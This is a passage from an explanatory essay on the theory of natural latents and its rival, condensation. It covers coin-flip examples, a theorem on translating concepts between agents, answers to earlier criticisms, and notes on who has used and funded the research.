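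If the possible biases are 0.4 and 0.6, mediation still holds exactly, but a group of ten flips now gives the wrong answer 27% of the time, so the bias is no longer close to a natural latent. It is close to one again if each group has several hundred flips. Whether the bias qualifies therefore depends on how the observer divides up the flips. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing observations into a few large groups because this makes their error bounds much better.

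When a latent variable is continuous, no finite amount of data determines it exactly, so its remaining entropy is infinite. Even temperature therefore fails the redundancy condition unless someone rounds it. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem in their own calculation by using a coarser variable. They let a coin's bias be anything from 0 to 1, take two groups of 1,000 flips, and ask only whether most flips in the first group are heads. The second group leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. It would leave much more uncertainty about a finer variable, such as the bias to three decimal places.

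### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

The main theorem is a reason to pay attention to these two conditions. Alice and Bob each model the same observations and make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her latent variable can always be worked out from the value of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent variable turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if hers is a natural latent.

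The first half of the proof shows that Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Alice's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. The second half derives the redundancy conditions from the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ contains everything it shares with X₂. If the guarantee covers that choice, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well.

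Any two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other. Wentworth admires uniqueness results of this kind in information theory, and his earlier definitions of abstraction lacked one.

The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's variable leaves at most δ bits of shared information unexplained, and each part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For the coin with bias 0.1 or 0.9, δ is 0 and ε is 0.0027, so an agent's model that fully explains the flips leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the bias, even if the agent has never heard of biased coins.

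The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts and on the probability of every observation. It also requires Bob's latent variables to explain all of the connection between the parts. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's variable is an encrypted copy of the bias, it determines the bias, but Alice may never be able to decode it. The theorem also applies if Bob memorizes the first ten flips, in which case the translation consists of counting heads, though most people would hesitate to say that he has the concept of bias.

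### How the new definition meets the criticisms of 2023

| Criticism | After *Natural Latents* |
|---|---|
| The theorems need infinite limits | Answered: two finite parts are enough, and the errors have explicit bounds |
| Many claims have only proof sketches | Answered for the new definition |
| The theory ignores how systems represent abstractions | Open: an encrypted summary still counts |
| The result depends on the choice of variables | Now a stated assumption |
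| No theorem supports universality | Partly answered: the guarantee holds if the agents meet its conditions |
| No theorem shows that abstractions are discrete or small | Open |
| There are few experiments | Open: the paper's one numerical example is a coin |

The answer on finite systems is the clearest gain. Someone could now divide Soares's windows into two groups and ask what can be learned from each group about windows in general. The circularity complaint remains, though, because people still have to collect the windows first.

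The theorem only partly supports universality. It shows that a learner's model must contain the information in a natural latent, but not that the learner will represent it as a separate, usable concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often will, because a system with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that explains the connection, and a system that must cope with faulty inputs should favour one that it can recover from any input. Both arguments are sensible but could be wrong about a particular network. The paper also doesn't show that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals some quantity calculated from X₂, and the parts are otherwise independent.

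Wentworth and Lorell rely on other people's work for evidence that concepts converge in practice, including a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that suggests different modern networks largely share internal representations. This supports the claim that concepts converge, but it would support Wentworth and Lorell's explanation only if the shared representations were natural latents and the idiosyncratic ones were not. Researchers could check this by training separate networks on data with known latent variables, some recoverable from every part of the data and some not, and seeing which variables a simple probe can read in all the networks. Such a test would also show whether translation is feasible, which the theorem leaves open.

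### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat proposed a rival formalization in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025). Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep the answers to a known list of questions in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Material that several answers share, such as the theory of differential equations, should therefore go in its own notebook.

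In the mathematical version, the questions are *given variables*, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the amount of text. A clerk can use the general notebooks to read the specialized ones, so each notebook counts only for the information it adds to the more general ones. For any set of questions, the total can't be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set.

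The coin with bias 0.1 or 0.9 shows how this identifies a concept. Visitors may ask for the first ten flips, the second ten, or both.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one group | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with all 20 flips | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| A separate notebook for each group | 5.69 | 11.37 |
| One for the bias and one for each group | 5.69 | 10.38 |
| Theoretical minimum | 5.69 | 10.38 |

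Only the arrangement with a notebook for the bias does well in both columns. It misses the minimum for one group by 0.0027 bits, which is also the amount by which redundancy failed.

*A summary of condensation* proves that any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation, with the latent in the top notebook and the details of each part in its own. Conversely, a condensation always provides a weaker kind of natural latent, one that can be recovered from all the parts but one. The condensation provides the full kind when smaller groups of parts have nothing extra in common. Eisenstat's agreement theorem includes the exact version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem as a special case. If two people condense the same data perfectly, then for any set of questions, the notebook for that set and the ones above it together contain the same information in both systems.

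This partly answers the criticism about discreteness, because condensation divides shared information into pieces, whereas a natural latent lumps it together. In one example, points fall into four clusters that form two pairs, and a good condensation has separate variables for the centre of each cluster and the centre of each pair. But condensation gives only one latent variable to each set of given variables. A gear's speed and temperature are both available from every patch of the gear, so they would share a latent variable. They would get separate ones only if the given variables included something else, such as the surrounding air, which has the gear's temperature but not its rotation.

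Condensation still has two of the older problems. Demski describes clerks who follow instructions perfectly and whose mental effort isn't counted, so an encrypted notebook would score as well as a readable one. Someone also has to choose the given variables. Demski treats them as the questions people care about, which gives a reason for the choice but makes the resulting concepts depend on those questions. His follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, acknowledges that both theories get agreement on many concepts by assuming agreement on a few variables.

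### Who has used the definitions

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. One recent output is a paper on "factored space models", another theory of how levels of abstraction relate. Its authors include Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Leon Lang, who was one of the 2023 reviewers. Jenner later stood by that review's criticisms but thought that people discussed natural abstractions much less than before, partly because other kinds of safety research had attracted more attention.

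Funders backed the programme throughout. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the posts that Wentworth collected in *Abstraction 2020*, and it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the 2025 paper. Anyone who judged the programme by its first definition would have been judging a formula that its author called trivial as it stood.

So far, natural latents have mainly been used to develop more theory. The theorems connecting them to condensation are useful evidence, because other people proved them and they show that two definitions with different motivations largely agree. *Elementary condensation*, a reader's attempt to work through Eisenstat's forty pages of mathematics, is a sign of interest. An application would be stronger evidence. One forum commenter asked for any sign that Wentworth's work could identify the concepts a real language model uses, and contrasted that work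 with research that had already found concepts such as truth-telling and Arabic inside such models.
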